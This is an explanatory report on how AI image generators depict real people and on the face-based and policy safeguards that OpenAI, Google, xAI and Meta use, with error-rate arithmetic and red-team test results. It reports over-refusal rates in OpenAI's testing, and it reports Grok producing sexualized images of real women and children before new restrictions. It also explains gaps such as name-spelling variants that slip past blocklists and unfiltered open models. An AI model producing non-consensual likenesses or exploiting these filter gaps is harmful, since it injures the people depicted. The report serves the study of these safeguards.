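# Who face-based safeguards protect in AI image generation

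## How does an image generator depict a real person, and how does face matching work?

An AI image generator is a program that makes a picture from a written description, an existing photo, or both. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI each include one. Other generators are "open", meaning anyone can download the model and run it privately on a good home computer. People make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's models alone, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). An authentic-looking AI picture of a real person doing something they never did is usually called a deepfake. Sexual or intimate pictures of a person, real or synthetic, that others make or share without that person's consent are called non-consensual intimate imagery, or NCII.

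The companies that run image generators, and the social networks where the images are posted, have likeness safeguards, which are meant to stop or remove AI-made depictions that the person shown did not agree to. A likeness is the features that let a viewer recognize a particular real person in a picture. Face-based safeguards are likeness safeguards that analyse a face to match it to a known person, recognize someone famous, or estimate an age. Whom they can protect depends on how the picture was made and what software can infer from a face.

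A person's likeness includes more than their face. In *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation*, Bariach, Hogan and McBride (2024) reviewed court cases going back to 1858 and concluded that likeness depends on what viewers recognize, not on any single objective trait. In one case, a man sued the rapper Cardi B over an album cover showing a model whose face was not visible, with what the man said were his own back tattoos. The court let the jury decide whether the man was identifiable. Software that analyses only faces cannot match a picture like that to a person.

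### Typing a name

Developers train an image generator on a very large collection of captioned pictures, most of them from the web. Most recent generators are diffusion models. During training, developers add random noise to each picture, and the model learns to remove it, using the caption as a guide. Once trained, the model can start from pure noise and produce a new picture that fits a new caption. If a great many captions contain one actor's name, the model also learns which face goes with that name, and a user can then generate a picture of the actor just by typing the name.

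An image generator can show a real person's face in poses and places that no camera recorded. Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, call this imitation, as distinct from memorization, in which a model reproduces a particular training photo. They tested versions of Stable Diffusion, a popular family of open generators, and found that the models needed hundreds of training photos of a person before they could imitate that person's face.

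Prompting with a name therefore works mainly for famous people. Bariach and colleagues point out that public datasets hold many labelled photos of public figures. A model trained on many people but few pictures of each tends to produce average, indistinct faces. If someone asks for a dentist in Leeds by name, the model will produce a generic face rather than the dentist's. Companies define fame differently, so in practice a public figure is anyone a company's policy or recognition system treats as widely known, and everyone else is a private individual.

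### Supplying a photo

An image generator can easily depict a person, famous or not, when the user gives it a reference photo, which is a picture of that person for the output to resemble. For a private individual, a few holiday pictures from a public profile are enough.

The older way of using such photos is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of new pictures. Google's DreamBooth made it possible to add a particular person to a model this way, and hobbyists then took up low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which needs less computing power. LoRA leaves the model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned, unchanged and trains only some small matrices added alongside them. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) report in *Deepfakes on Demand* that this can take as few as 20 photos, about 15 minutes and a graphics card with 24 GB of memory, which a consumer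 computer can have. The result is a small file that others can download and add to the same base model. They can then generate images of that person, too, by typing a name. The people Hawkins and colleagues found depicted this way ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers.

Newer methods skip the training altogether. *No Way To Steal My Face* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes them in two stages. An encoder already trained on a large set of faces extracts a numerical summary of the person's features from the photo. The generator then uses that summary, along with the text prompt, to build the picture without changing its weights. Earlier defences let people protect a photo before posting it by adding an invisible disturbance that makes fine-tuning on it go wrong. Xiong and colleagues found that these defences lose much of their effect against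 the newer methods, which don't use fine-tuning.

General-purpose editing models gave this ability to people without technical knowledge. In *FLUX.1 Kontext*, Batifol, Diagne and colleagues (2025) trained one on millions of examples, each consisting of a starting image, an instruction and the intended result. The model converts the user's photo into tokens, which are small blocks of numerical code, and places them next to the tokens of the new picture so it can draw on the original at every step. It generates a picture in three to five seconds. In one demonstration, the starting photo shows a woman with something over her face. The user asks the model to remove it, then to show her taking a selfie in the streets of Freiburg, then to add snow, and her appearance stays consistent across the pictures.

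The resemblance was not always so good. In a comparison in *Training for Identity, Inference for Controllability* (2025), meant to show the strengths of a rival method, FLUX.1 Kontext had serious trouble keeping a person's identity when the new picture had a very different layout, such as a full-body shot made from a close-up portrait. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), that September release is better at preserving the subjects of reference photos. In the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), a safety document of the same date, OpenAI wrote that the added realism could, without safeguards, make deepfakes more convincing.

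For a few days in July 2026, Meta combined the two routes. Its new image model, Muse Image, had a feature that let users tag any adult's public Instagram account and put that person's likeness into a picture. The user typed a username, much as they might type a film star's name, and the account supplied the likeness. Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026) reports that the people depicted were not notified and had to opt out if they objected. On 10 July Meta (2026) withdrew the feature, conceding that it had "missed the mark".

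### From a face to a score

Face matching is a way of deciding whether two pictures show the same person. A detector first finds each face in a picture and returns a box around it, usually with the positions of landmarks such as the eyes, nose tip and mouth corners. If the face is tiny, turned away or behind a hand, the detector may return nothing, and the process stops there. Otherwise the software aligns the face by rotating, scaling and cropping the picture until the landmarks sit in standard positions, so that a tilted head does not count as a difference between people.

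A face recognition model then computes a face template, or embedding, from the aligned picture. The template is a list of numbers, commonly 128 or 512. Engineers train the model on many photos of many people until two photos of the same person produce lists that are close together and photos of different people produce lists that are far apart. No single number measures the length of the nose or the distance between the eyes.

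To compare two templates the software computes a similarity score. A common choice is cosine similarity, which treats each template as an arrow and measures how nearly two arrows point the same way:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

Two arrows pointing in the same direction score 1, and two at right angles score 0. If templates had only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would score (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) would score 0. People who build image generators use the same tool to measure how well a face is preserved. Batifol and colleagues, for example, compared face embeddings from before and after an edit.

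Finally, the software compares the score with a threshold and reports that the two faces are the same person if the score is at or above it. These scores are not probabilities, according to *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the best-known tests of face recognition software. A score of 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance of a match. Some developers score from 0 to 1, some from 0 to 100 and some from 300 to 10,000, and the right threshold can change with a new version of the same product.

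A phone that unlocks for its owner makes a one-to-one (1:1) comparison between the face in front of the camera and one template on file. A one-to-many (1:N) search compares a new face with a gallery, the set of templates that an operator has on file. Adding a person's template to the gallery is called enrolment. A safeguard needs a 1:N search to decide whether an unlabelled picture shows any one of many protected people. This is harder than a single comparison because, when the person is not in the gallery, the software has to give a low score to all N faces in it.

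A police investigator can review the most similar faces by eye without using a threshold. NIST recommends thresholds for automatic uses, such as boarding an aircraft, where false alarms must be rare and people seldom step in. A check on billions of pictures a week is clearly an automatic use of this kind.

### Counting the errors

A hypothetical service wants to catch fakes of its members. Its engineers start by scoring twenty pairs of photos for facial similarity. Ten pairs each show one person twice and score 0.91, 0.88, 0.84, 0.79, 0.76, 0.72, 0.68, 0.64, 0.55 and 0.47. The other ten pairs each show two different people and score 0.66, 0.52, 0.45, 0.41, 0.36, 0.31, 0.27, 0.22, 0.15 and 0.08.

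With the threshold at 0.60, the software wrongly rejects two of the ten same-person pairs, so its false non-match rate (FNMR), the share of same-person pairs it rejects, is 20%. It wrongly accepts one of the ten different-person pairs, the one that scored 0.66, so its false match rate (FMR) is 10%. NIST advises testers to measure the false match rate on pairs of similar age, sex and ethnicity, because telling apart people who differ widely in these traits is a weak test.

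The engineers enrol three members and run searches. Suppose ten uploads show a member and get the same ten scores against the right template as the same-person pairs did. The search misses two of them, so the false negative identification rate (FNIR), the share of searches for people in the gallery that fail to find them, is 20%. Ten more uploads show people who never enrolled. The software compares each upload with all three templates, and the highest score for each is 0.66, 0.63, 0.61, 0.52, 0.51, 0.44, 0.40, 0.37, 0.33 and 0.28. Three of these reach the threshold, so the false positive identification rate (FPIR), the share of searches for absent people that still return a match, is 30%. This is well above the false match rate because each stranger had three chances to match.

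| Threshold | FNMR | FMR | FNIR | FPIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10% | 20% | 10% | 50% |
| 0.60 | 20% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 0.70 | 40% | 0% | 40% | 0% |

Real systems make far fewer errors than this one, but the trade-off is the same. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms and more misses, and a lower threshold gives the reverse. To lower both at once, an operator needs better software or better photos. According to NIST, operators usually set the threshold to get a false alarm rate they can accept, and that threshold determines the miss rate. They also tend to use one threshold for everyone, since the software usually cannot adjust to the person in the picture. The same threshold can give different error rates for different groups of people, a gap NIST calls a demographic differential.

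When the search in a likeness safeguard misses a member, a fake of that member gets through. A false alarm instead affects a user whose harmless picture the service blocks, or a stranger whose photo the service shows to a member as a suspected fake.

### Four things that software does with a face

People use "facial recognition" loosely for operations that cover quite different sets of people. The simplest is face detection, which works for everybody whose face the detector can find and needs no information about who they are. Some useful rules require only detection. For example, a generator that refuses to undress anyone in an uploaded photo applies an identity-independent check, which covers any real person without identifying them.

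Matching a face to a person requires a template of that person's face, so it covers only people who have enrolled themselves or whom someone else has enrolled.

Face matching can also recognize celebrities, using a gallery they did not help create. Verma and colleagues needed to know which training images showed a given celebrity, since captions often name people who are not in the picture. They collected up to ten photos of each celebrity with a search engine, checked them by hand, computed embeddings, and counted an image as showing the celebrity if its similarity to any of those photos passed a threshold. A large model that handles both text and images may not need a gallery, because it has learned famous faces from captioned photos much as a generator does. Neither method covers people who are not famous.

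Age estimation gives an age or age range from a single face without identifying the person. It needs no enrolment and in principle covers everyone. Unlike face matching, it can be wrong by some years in either direction. If the software estimates that a 16-year-old girl is 21, she will count as an adult.

A company can therefore run face analysis on every picture its systems handle and still be unable to tell that one shows a particular private individual.

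### Where a safeguard can act

A safeguard can act on the request, the finished image, or the published post. OpenAI uses the first two kinds in ChatGPT. Before generation, a language model checks the request against the company's policies. A separate safety model then examines the text and any uploaded images together. This is useful because a harmless photo and a harmless-looking sentence can combine into a harmful edit. The same model examines the finished image before the user sees it. Its developers trained it to reason about the user's intent and content policy, and OpenAI describes no step that compares a face with templates in a gallery.

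The information available to a safeguard differs at each stage of image generation. A request may contain a name, which a filter can block. A reference photo commonly arrives without a name, and a prompt like "put her in a swimsuit" doesn't identify anyone. The finished image contains a face even when the user described a celebrity without naming them, so a check at that stage can catch a likeness that a text filter missed.

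AI-generated pictures are often posted on a site whose company had no part in making them and doesn't have the prompt. The company can search the faces in posts for people who have enrolled, or it can wait for complaints. Sometimes a platform doesn't need face matching because the user has already identified the person. In Vibes, Meta's feed of AI-made clips, a user can add another person to a picture or video by typing their username. According to Meta's *How to create images and videos of yourself or others*, that person is notified if the user posts the result and can delete it, even if it is still a draft.

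Someone who runs an open model at home avoids both of the generator's checks. Open models may come with filters, but as Hawkins and colleagues note, a user can run the model without them. Others can then step in only when the picture is posted. Bariach and colleagues argue that most of the harm arises at that stage, when other people see the picture, since whoever made it knows that it is artificial. That is persuasive for a faked photo of a politician, but less so for a sexual picture of a classmate, which many people would think wrongs her even if it never left the computer it was made on.

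## Whose likeness do image generators refuse to produce?

Companies that run image generators publish their rules on likeness in usage policies and system cards. A usage policy lists what customers may not do. A system card comes out with a new model and describes the risks its maker foresaw and the software meant to contain them, usually with some test results. A company can forbid something in its policy without having any means of detecting it.

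### From blocked names to an opt-out

In October 2023 OpenAI added the image generator DALL·E 3 to ChatGPT and tried to stop it from drawing any public figure. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), ChatGPT refused some requests outright, and OpenAI kept a blocklist of names. ChatGPT also rewrote prompts, so that a request for Kim Jong-un playing the ukulele on a Hawaiian beach became a request for a political leader doing so. A classifier (a program that sorts things into categories) then checked the finished picture for public figures. OpenAI added this check after a trial in which the model sometimes drew celebrities the user hadn't named, for example in response to "a famous pop-star". On 500 test prompts that asked for public figures, the early version drew one in 2.5% of its pictures, and the released version drew none. On 500 harder prompts from the trial, about 0.7%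 of attempts still produced a public figure.

DALL·E 3 generated images from text, so the likenesses of private individuals were rarely at issue. Its successor in ChatGPT, 4o image generation, could also alter photos that users uploaded. When OpenAI launched it in March 2025, the company relaxed its policy on public figures. Under OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), ChatGPT would depict adult public figures on request, with the same limits that applied to uploaded photos of anyone else. OpenAI aimed to block erotic pictures, photorealistic pictures of public figures under 18, and material that broke its rules on violence, hateful imagery or instructions for crime. Public figures could opt out of being depicted. OpenAI expected the change to allow uses in education, history, satire and political speech, which the old block had prevented along with abuse.

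Joanne Jang, who led work on model behaviour at OpenAI, defended the opt-out in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025). She did not want the company's staff to judge who was "important enough" to protect, and an opt-out list let people decide for themselves. This is a good argument against a blocklist, since somebody has to compile one and will leave people off it. But people can only opt out if they know the form exists, and OpenAI did not explain how ChatGPT would recognize someone on the list from an uploaded photo with no name attached. One reader asked Jang about opt-outs for "normal" figures, which is the harder case because OpenAI offered the form only to public figures.

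For everyone else, OpenAI relied on a rule about consent. *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (OpenAI, July 2025) told users that they could not edit an image of any real individual without that person's explicit consent. The software could not enforce this rule as written. A classifier sorted each uploaded photo as showing a realistic adult, a realistic child, or no realistic person, so ChatGPT could tell that a photo showed an adult but not whether that adult had consented. It could enforce rules about content, and OpenAI described heightened safeguards against sexual deepfakes of any kind. But private individuals had no form like the one for public figures, and relied on users to follow the consent rule.

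Stricter checks also block more acceptable requests. In the March 2025 tests, OpenAI reran thousands of conversations in which outside testers had tried to get forbidden pictures. With checks on the prompt and the output alone, the system avoided unsafe results 95.5% of the time and wrongly refused about 6% of acceptable requests. When ChatGPT could also refuse on its own judgement, the system avoided unsafe results 97.1% of the time, but wrongful refusals rose to about 14%. On prompts modelled on everyday use, wrongful refusals stayed below 1%. OpenAI's two system cards for its 2026 image models give no figure for wrongful refusals.

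### What ChatGPT blocks now

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November 2026, do not mention public figures. They forbid non-consensual intimate content, harassment, defamation and impersonation, as well as the use of someone's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". That condition makes the likeness rule narrower than the July 2025 version, which required consent for any edit. For example, turning a colleague's photo into an obvious cartoon without consent no longer breaks the rule.

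ChatGPT enforces these rules with the checks already described, on the request, the uploaded photo and the finished image. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) reports a test with 3,112 prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures. An automated grader judged each result ten times, and by its consensus 685 pictures broke the rules. The check on images caught 598 of them and the check on prompts caught 529. Together, the two checks caught 658 and missed 27, which is 3.9% of the rule-breaking pictures and 0.9% of all the pictures.

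OpenAI repeated the test for the model's thinking mode, in which the model reasons and uses tools before it draws. This mode produced far fewer forbidden pictures, 464 in 6,944 attempts, because OpenAI had trained the model to turn a forbidden request into an acceptable picture. But the checks missed 58 of the 464, or 12.5%, presumably because the training had already removed the blatant cases and the remaining pictures were harder to judge. Forbidden pictures got past the checks in 0.8% of all attempts, about the same share as before.

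When OpenAI tested ChatGPT Images 2.5, released in September, it again used prompts written to break its rules and counted how often the model made a safe picture, the checks stopped an unsafe one, or an unsafe picture reached the user. It tested two versions of the new model, Sunburst (the main one) and Flare, alongside Images 2.0.

| Share of test prompts that got an unsafe picture through | 2.5 Sunburst | 2.5 Flare | 2.0 |
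|---|---|---|---|
| All categories | 1.09% | 1.41% | 1.64% |
| Sexual | 0.52% | 1.04% | 2.07% |
| Political | 0.35% | 0.71% | 1.06% |
| Abuse | 1.69% | 2.54% | 2.54% |
| "Other" | 1.64% | 1.53% | 2.08% |

Sunburst did better than Images 2.0 in almost every category, and its failure rate in the sexual category was a quarter as high, but OpenAI notes that none of the differences is statistically significant. OpenAI does not give the number of sexual prompts, but the smallest number that fits the percentages is 193. If that is right, Sunburst let through one unsafe picture and Images 2.0 let through four, a difference that could easily be chance. The table cannot be used to work out how many deepfakes ChatGPT makes in a week, because ordinary users do not write prompts like these. The two cards also give different failure rates for Images 2.0, 0.9% in April's test and 1.64% in September's.

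ChatGPT avoids harm differently in the sexual category than in the others. When given political prompts meant to cause trouble, Sunburst made a safe picture 90.4% of the time. For sexual prompts, it made a safe picture only 10.4% of the time, and the filters around the model stopped another 89.1%. So nearly all of ChatGPT's protection against sexual pictures comes from those filters. This is a good reason to worry about open models, which users can run without filters.

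No row in these figures isolates real people. The sexual category does not distinguish an invented woman from a user's ex-girlfriend. "Other" includes fabricated or compromising depictions of real people, but OpenAI pools them with religious figures, religious satire, attempts to trick the system and requests made through images. The 1.64% in that row is therefore not a failure rate for deepfakes, and neither card reports one.

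Neither card describes a gallery of faces, and OpenAI's usage policy forbids customers from building a facial recognition database without the consent of the people in it. The safety model may well recognize some famous faces, but OpenAI does not report how often it does so or what happens as a result.

OpenAI also does not break the results down by whether the person shown is famous, or by sex or ethnicity. It could do at least some of this, since for the March 2025 addendum it sorted generated people by apparent gender, race and skin tone to see how varied they were. It found, for instance, that 79% of the individuals drawn for prompts such as "a doctor" were male. It published no such breakdown of the pictures that its safety checks missed. The cards therefore do not show whether ChatGPT blocks sexual edits of dark-skinned women as reliably as those of light-skinned women, or whether it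 protects people who are not famous as well as it protects celebrities.

### Sora's characters

In its video app, Sora, OpenAI ended up with the opposite default for famous people. Soon after it released the Sora 2 model in 2025, users made realistic videos of dead celebrities, including one of Martin Luther King stealing from a grocery store. Bryan Cranston, the star of *Breaking Bad*, found unauthorized versions of himself and went to SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI puts more guardrails on celebrity likenesses after Cranston leads pushback*, OpenAI issued a joint statement with Hollywood representatives promising to better protect the voices and likenesses of people who had not opted in. OpenAI also blocked King's likeness, though it maintained that there were strong free speech interests in depicting historical figures.

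OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) describes the system in its final form. Users could record their appearance and voice as a "character", originally called a cameo. Only they decided who could put the character in a video, and they could withdraw permission at any time. They could see every video that contained it, including other people's unpublished drafts, and delete or report any of them. A stricter optional setting limited embarrassing situations and major changes to their appearance. OpenAI tried to block Sora from depicting public figures unless they had made characters of themselves, whereas its 2025 policy for ChatGPT had allowed such depictions unless the person objected.

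Consent protections were weaker for private individuals who had never used Sora. A user could upload a photo of friends or family and turn it into a video after attesting that the people pictured had agreed. OpenAI did not describe any check of this claim. It limited the content of these videos more tightly than that of videos with characters, and it watermarked any the user shared.

The feature no longer exists because OpenAI closed the Sora app and website on 26 April 2026, less than five weeks after publishing that account of its safeguards. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* lists 24 September as the end date for the API, which let other companies build on the model. Neither of the 2026 system cards for ChatGPT Images describes anything like a character that its owner controls.

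### Google's celebrity filter and its complaint form

Google's general rules apply to everybody. Its *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans using its AI products to make non-consensual intimate imagery, or to impersonate any individual, living or dead, in order to deceive. Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic work. It says on a support page about these rules that its automated systems and human reviewers look for attempts to use someone's image without consent. Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app*, which sets out what the chatbot should avoid producing, has no rule on likeness, but it rules out pornography altogether, which protects people whether or not Gemini can identify them.

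Google has specific controls for celebrities in the image and video tools it sells to software developers. Google Cloud's documentation for Gemini's image generation lists a filter category called "Celebrity or child", which covers photorealistic depictions that violate its safety policies and applies to both the prompt and the output image. For video, Google Cloud has a "Celebrity" category. Developers also get a setting called ProminentPeople, which according to Google controls whether the model may generate celebrities. No setting of this kind could work for a particular private individual, but a cruder one controls whether the model may generate people at all.

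These filters may check faces as well as names. In a post on Google's developer forum, *Licensed celebrity likeness blocked by "prominent individuals" filter*, a developer building a service that made videos of an artist from reference photos reported that the filter blocked the work despite a signed licence from the artist. This is a single complaint, and the artist's name may have been in the prompt. But it shows a weakness of any rule based on fame, which is that a filter can detect that a person is well known without detecting whether that person has agreed.

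Adults who believe someone has used the Gemini app to generate or alter their likeness without consent can also file a complaint with Google. They sign in with a personal Google account, upload the image or video, and take a selfie with a liveness check, which tests that a real person is in front of the camera. Google uses the selfie to help verify that the complainant is the person depicted. An automated system first checks whether Google's AI made the image or video and rejects the complaint if it did not.

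Google's complaint process is a face-based safeguard that works for private individuals without enrolling them in a gallery, because the complainant supplies both faces for a one-to-one comparison. But the person must already have found the fake and have a copy of it, and must live in a region where Google offers selfie verification. Google does not treat the complaint as a request to remove the picture, for which it has a separate form. If it upholds the complaint, it may restrict or block the account of the user who made the picture, but it does not send the complainant updates on the investigation.

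### xAI's ban on undressing

In January 2026, after users had produced large numbers of sexualized pictures of women and children with Grok, xAI announced new restrictions on the chatbot, which also replies to users and edits pictures on the social network X. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) quotes the company's statement that it had taken technological measures against edits of real people "in revealing clothing such as bikinis". These measures applied to all users, including paying subscribers. SiliconANGLE's *After backlash, X restricts Grok from generating sexualized images of real people* (2026) reported that Grok would also stop generating images of real people in a state of undress in places where that was illegal.

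A block on undressing does not depend on who the person in the image is. The company did not explain in its statement how Grok detects that a photo shows a real person, or how often it fails.

The written rules came later. The policy in force since August, which the company publishes under the name SpaceXSI (2026), forbids users to undress real people or otherwise alter their images to show them in a sexual or intimate context. The equivalent list in an earlier xAI policy banned pornographic likenesses but did not mention undressing. The August policy also bans deceptive impersonation, defamatory depictions, and depictions that put someone in a false light, a legal term for giving a misleading and offensive impression of a person. It does not distinguish public figures from anyone else. A realistic picture of a senator or a neighbour eating an ice cream breaks none of these rules.

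xAI's *Reporting non-consensual intimate content* (2026) sets out a removal process for pictures that get past the safeguards. Anyone identifiable in an intimate image on Grok, whether real or synthetic, can report it without an account. The company promises to remove the image within 48 hours of a valid request. Unlike Google's complaint form, this process leads to removal, but it covers only intimate pictures.

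### Three days of Muse Image

Meta's short-lived feature for putting Instagram users into AI pictures launched with the Muse Image model on Tuesday 7 July 2026. According to CyberInsider, Meta opted in every public account automatically, and owners who wanted to opt out had to open a menu called "Sharing and reuse" and switch off reuse for both posts and reels. No other company covered here had opted people in by default.

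The Identity Theft Resource Center's *The Weekly Breach Breakdown* describes a trial in which a reporter at CNET, a technology news site, put a colleague's face on a pirate in less than a minute. The colleague didn't know until the reporter told her. Meta could have notified her, as it notifies people whom users add to clips in Vibes.

Objections came quickly, many from people who represent celebrities. Axios reported that Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, called the feature an "egregious invasion" of privacy. CAA, a large talent agency, wanted Meta to ask for consent first. On Thursday SAG-AFTRA advised its members and all other Instagram users to opt out. *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash*, by Bueno Rebolledo and Dey for Reuters, reports that the actor Hannah Einbinder urged her followers to turn the feature off. Meta replied that the tool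 had built-in protections against violent, sexual or defamatory pictures of real people. Alexandr Wang, who runs the Meta laboratory that built the model, told Axios that the company was considering what to do next.

Within a day or so, Meta decided to stop letting users call up public accounts to make pictures of people. It announced the change on Friday afternoon in a paragraph added to the top of its launch post, *Introducing Muse Image* (2026), but kept the model itself available. *Meta's Muse image rollout shows why transparency matters in AI* (2026), a review by the law firm CMS, notes that even people who had opted out did not know whether Meta would keep or delete the pictures that users had already made of them.

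In this episode, "public" referred to an account setting, not fame. The feature exposed anyone with an open account, whether a film star or a baker showing off her cakes, but not a film star whose account was closed. The people with the power to embarrass Meta were mostly from the entertainment business, but when they got the feature withdrawn, it was withdrawn for everyone.

The baker gained fairly little, however, because a user can still save a photo from her open account and upload it. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video* (2026), the model can combine many reference images, including images of people. Meta describes an invisible watermark, Content Seal, which is meant to survive cropping and screenshots so that others can check whether its AI made a picture. Meta describes no step that establishes who is in a reference photo or whether they agreed. The watermark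 may help the baker prove that a circulating picture is fake, but it doesn't stop anyone from making it.

### Fame and consent

Sorted by whom they cover, the published rules look like this.

| Product | Rules that depend on fame | Rules that cover any real person |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Opt-out for public figures (2025) | No intimate or deceptive use of a likeness without consent |
| Sora (closed 2026) | Public figures blocked unless they made a character | Uploader attests that the people in a photo agreed |
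| Google's generators | Celebrity filters for developers | No intimate imagery without consent, no deceptive impersonation; complaint with a selfie |
| Grok | None in the current policy | No undressing or sexual likenesses, no deceptive impersonation; removal on request |
| Muse Image | None in the launch posts | Protections against violent, sexual or defamatory pictures |

Most of the written rules protect private individuals as much as celebrities, but software can't enforce them equally before a picture is generated. It can recognize a famous name or face, and often a sexual request, whoever the target is, but it can't tell whether the person in a photo consented. A photo that a woman gave to her friend for a joke looks the same as one that a stranger copied from her profile.

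Private individuals are worst off when a picture is harmful but not sexual. Suppose someone makes a realistic image of a teacher asleep at his desk with a bottle beside him. If he were a celebrity, a filter for famous people might stop it. Since he is not, the company has to infer from the request alone that the picture is meant to humiliate him. OpenAI's safety model tries to make such inferences, and its "other" category includes compromising depictions of real people, but the request may contain nothing more suspicious than a bottle on a desk.

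Companies have mostly not disclosed how well these safeguards work. Among the documents discussed here, only OpenAI's give miss rates, and those do not separate real people from invented ones. Google Cloud's entry for its image filter does not define "celebrity". OpenAI has not explained how ChatGPT recognizes someone who has opted out, and Meta has not explained how Muse Image detects a defamatory picture of a person it cannot identify.

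## Which faces does a public-figure check recognize?

A rule about public figures protects only the people a company's software can recognize. If a filter cannot tell that the woman in a photo is a senator, it treats her as a private individual. Software can compare the names in a prompt with a list, compare a face with a gallery of celebrities, or use a model that handles both text and images to identify the person in a picture. Companies publish little about whom these methods cover in their image generators, so most of the evidence comes from services they sell for other purposes and from researchers' tests.

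### Lists of names

OpenAI used a blocklist of names for DALL·E 3, and other companies seem to do something similar. Hoag, Modas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*, gave 14 generators 1,809 prompts about celebrities, fictional characters and company logos. Some prompts gave a name, such as Daniel Craig's, and others only described how the person or character looked. Amazon's two generators and one from Runway refused almost every prompt that named a celebrity or a character. They refused prompts that only gave a description two to five times less often. The researchers, who work at Sony, took this as a sign that the companies combine name lists with checks on the finished image. They could not confirm it, because the error code was the same whatever had caused the refusal.

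Other generators refused far less. Google's Imagen 3 and Imagen 4 refused more than 5% of prompts only for comic-book heroes and villains, so they refused few requests for celebrities, although Google's guidelines describe celebrity safeguards on both the prompt and the image. The three open models refused nothing. A company can also protect celebrities by removing them from the training data. On average, only 7% or 8% of prompts that described a celebrity without a name produced anyone recognizable. One description of Craig mentioned short dark hair, blue eyes and a strong jaw, which many men have.

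A blocklist also needs to include every form of a name. Verma and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion could draw the actor Thandiwe Newton even though only 172 of its training images were labeled with that name. Another 12,177 were labeled "Thandie", and the model treated the two spellings as nearly the same. An exact-match filter would miss any spelling its developers left out.

### Galleries of famous faces

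Several technology companies have sold celebrity recognition to businesses that want to search their photo and video archives. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers it through a service called Rekognition. According to AWS's *Celebrity recognition compared to face search*, the software can recognize more than 100,000 celebrities, including athletes, politicians, business people and media figures. In a 2021 announcement, *Amazon Rekognition improves the accuracy of celebrity recognition, adds new attributes*, AWS also mentions online content creators and calls the set international. AWS gives no breakdown by country or sex. According to its *Amazon Rekognition FAQs*, the set is not exhaustive and depends on what customers need, so it probably favours people who appear often in customers' archives.

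Google chose a much narrower group. *Celebrity Recognition now available to approved media & entertainment customers* (Barnes and Schwartz, 2019) describes a service covering thousands of people from across the world, mainly actors and athletes who made their living by voluntarily appearing on television or in films. That definition leaves out most politicians. Customers could not add anyone, even for private use. BSR, a non-profit that Google had commissioned to carry out a human rights assessment, advised it to include only people who had "actively and deliberately sought a role in public life". Google Cloud scheduled the photo version to shut down on 16 September 2025. Google has not explained whether the celebrity filters in its image generators use a similar list.

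Microsoft also compares faces with a gallery of celebrity templates, and only approved customers can use the service. An older Microsoft post about its Video Indexer gave the number of celebrity faces as around a million. Even a gallery of a million people would include only about one person in 8,000 worldwide.

Google and BSR were worried about surveillance. A service that can name anybody in a photo is dangerous, so keeping the list of recognizable people short protects everyone left off it. But a likeness filter that uses the list cannot protect the people it leaves out. AWS and Google both let celebrities ask to be removed. An actor who did so would gain some privacy but lose protection from any deepfake filter that relied on the same list.

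Researchers often need a tool they can run themselves, and one option is a detector from GIPHY, a search engine for short animated images. GIPHY compiled its list of just over 2,300 people by taking every celebrity name from its 50,000 most popular searches. The list is public, but it includes only celebrities whom GIPHY's users searched for often.

GIPHY's detector was still in use in 2026, when *ForceForget* described a method for removing unwanted concepts from an image generator and used the detector to check that Stable Diffusion could still draw 110 celebrities afterwards. The 110 include Angelina Jolie, Jackie Chan and the murderer Charles Manson. The unaltered generator already drew all of them well enough for the detector to recognize. This is a reasonable check of whether the method damages a model's ability to draw famous people, but it can't show how well the generator or the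 detector handles a regional politician.

### Asking a model who is in the picture

A model that handles both text and images doesn't need a list of names to recognize public figures, but which faces it recognizes depends on whom photographers and websites have covered.

Hoag and colleagues used such a model, Qwen3-VL, to judge the pictures that their 14 generators made. They first tested it on 14,809 images that people had checked by hand, asking whether each contained any known character, celebrity or logo, without hinting at which one. The model was right 67.7% of the time, compared with 53.5% for always answering "no". When it correctly detected a single subject, it named the subject correctly 89.6% of the time. Its main error was reporting celebrities, characters or logos that were not there, which in a safeguard would mean blocking harmless pictures. These figures pool faces with cartoon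 characters and logos, so its accuracy on real people alone could be higher or lower.

*Seeing Candidates at Scale* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to find election front-runners in Instagram pictures. The model made errors in about 11.5% of cases on stories, the short-lived posts that often contain rough video snapshots, and did better on ordinary posts. The study included too few candidates to settle whether the model recognized women less reliably than men. Front-runners are among the most photographed politicians in any election, so city council candidates would probably be harder to recognize.

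### How many photos make a face known

Whether a generator can draw a person from their name also depends on whether it has learned their face. Verma and colleagues tried to find how many training photos of a person a model needs, a number they called the imitation threshold. Ideally, they would have trained many copies of a model, each with a different number of photos of the same person, but they estimated that this would cost about $10 million. Instead, they compared people who appeared different numbers of times in the training data of existing Stable Diffusion models.

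Researchers generated 1,000 pictures each of 400 celebrities and 400 politicians, and used face embeddings to measure how closely the pictures resembled each person's training photos. They then sorted the people by number of training photos and looked for the point at which the resemblance jumped.

| Model | Celebrities | Politicians |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5 | 364 photos | 234 photos |
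| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 527 photos | 369 photos |

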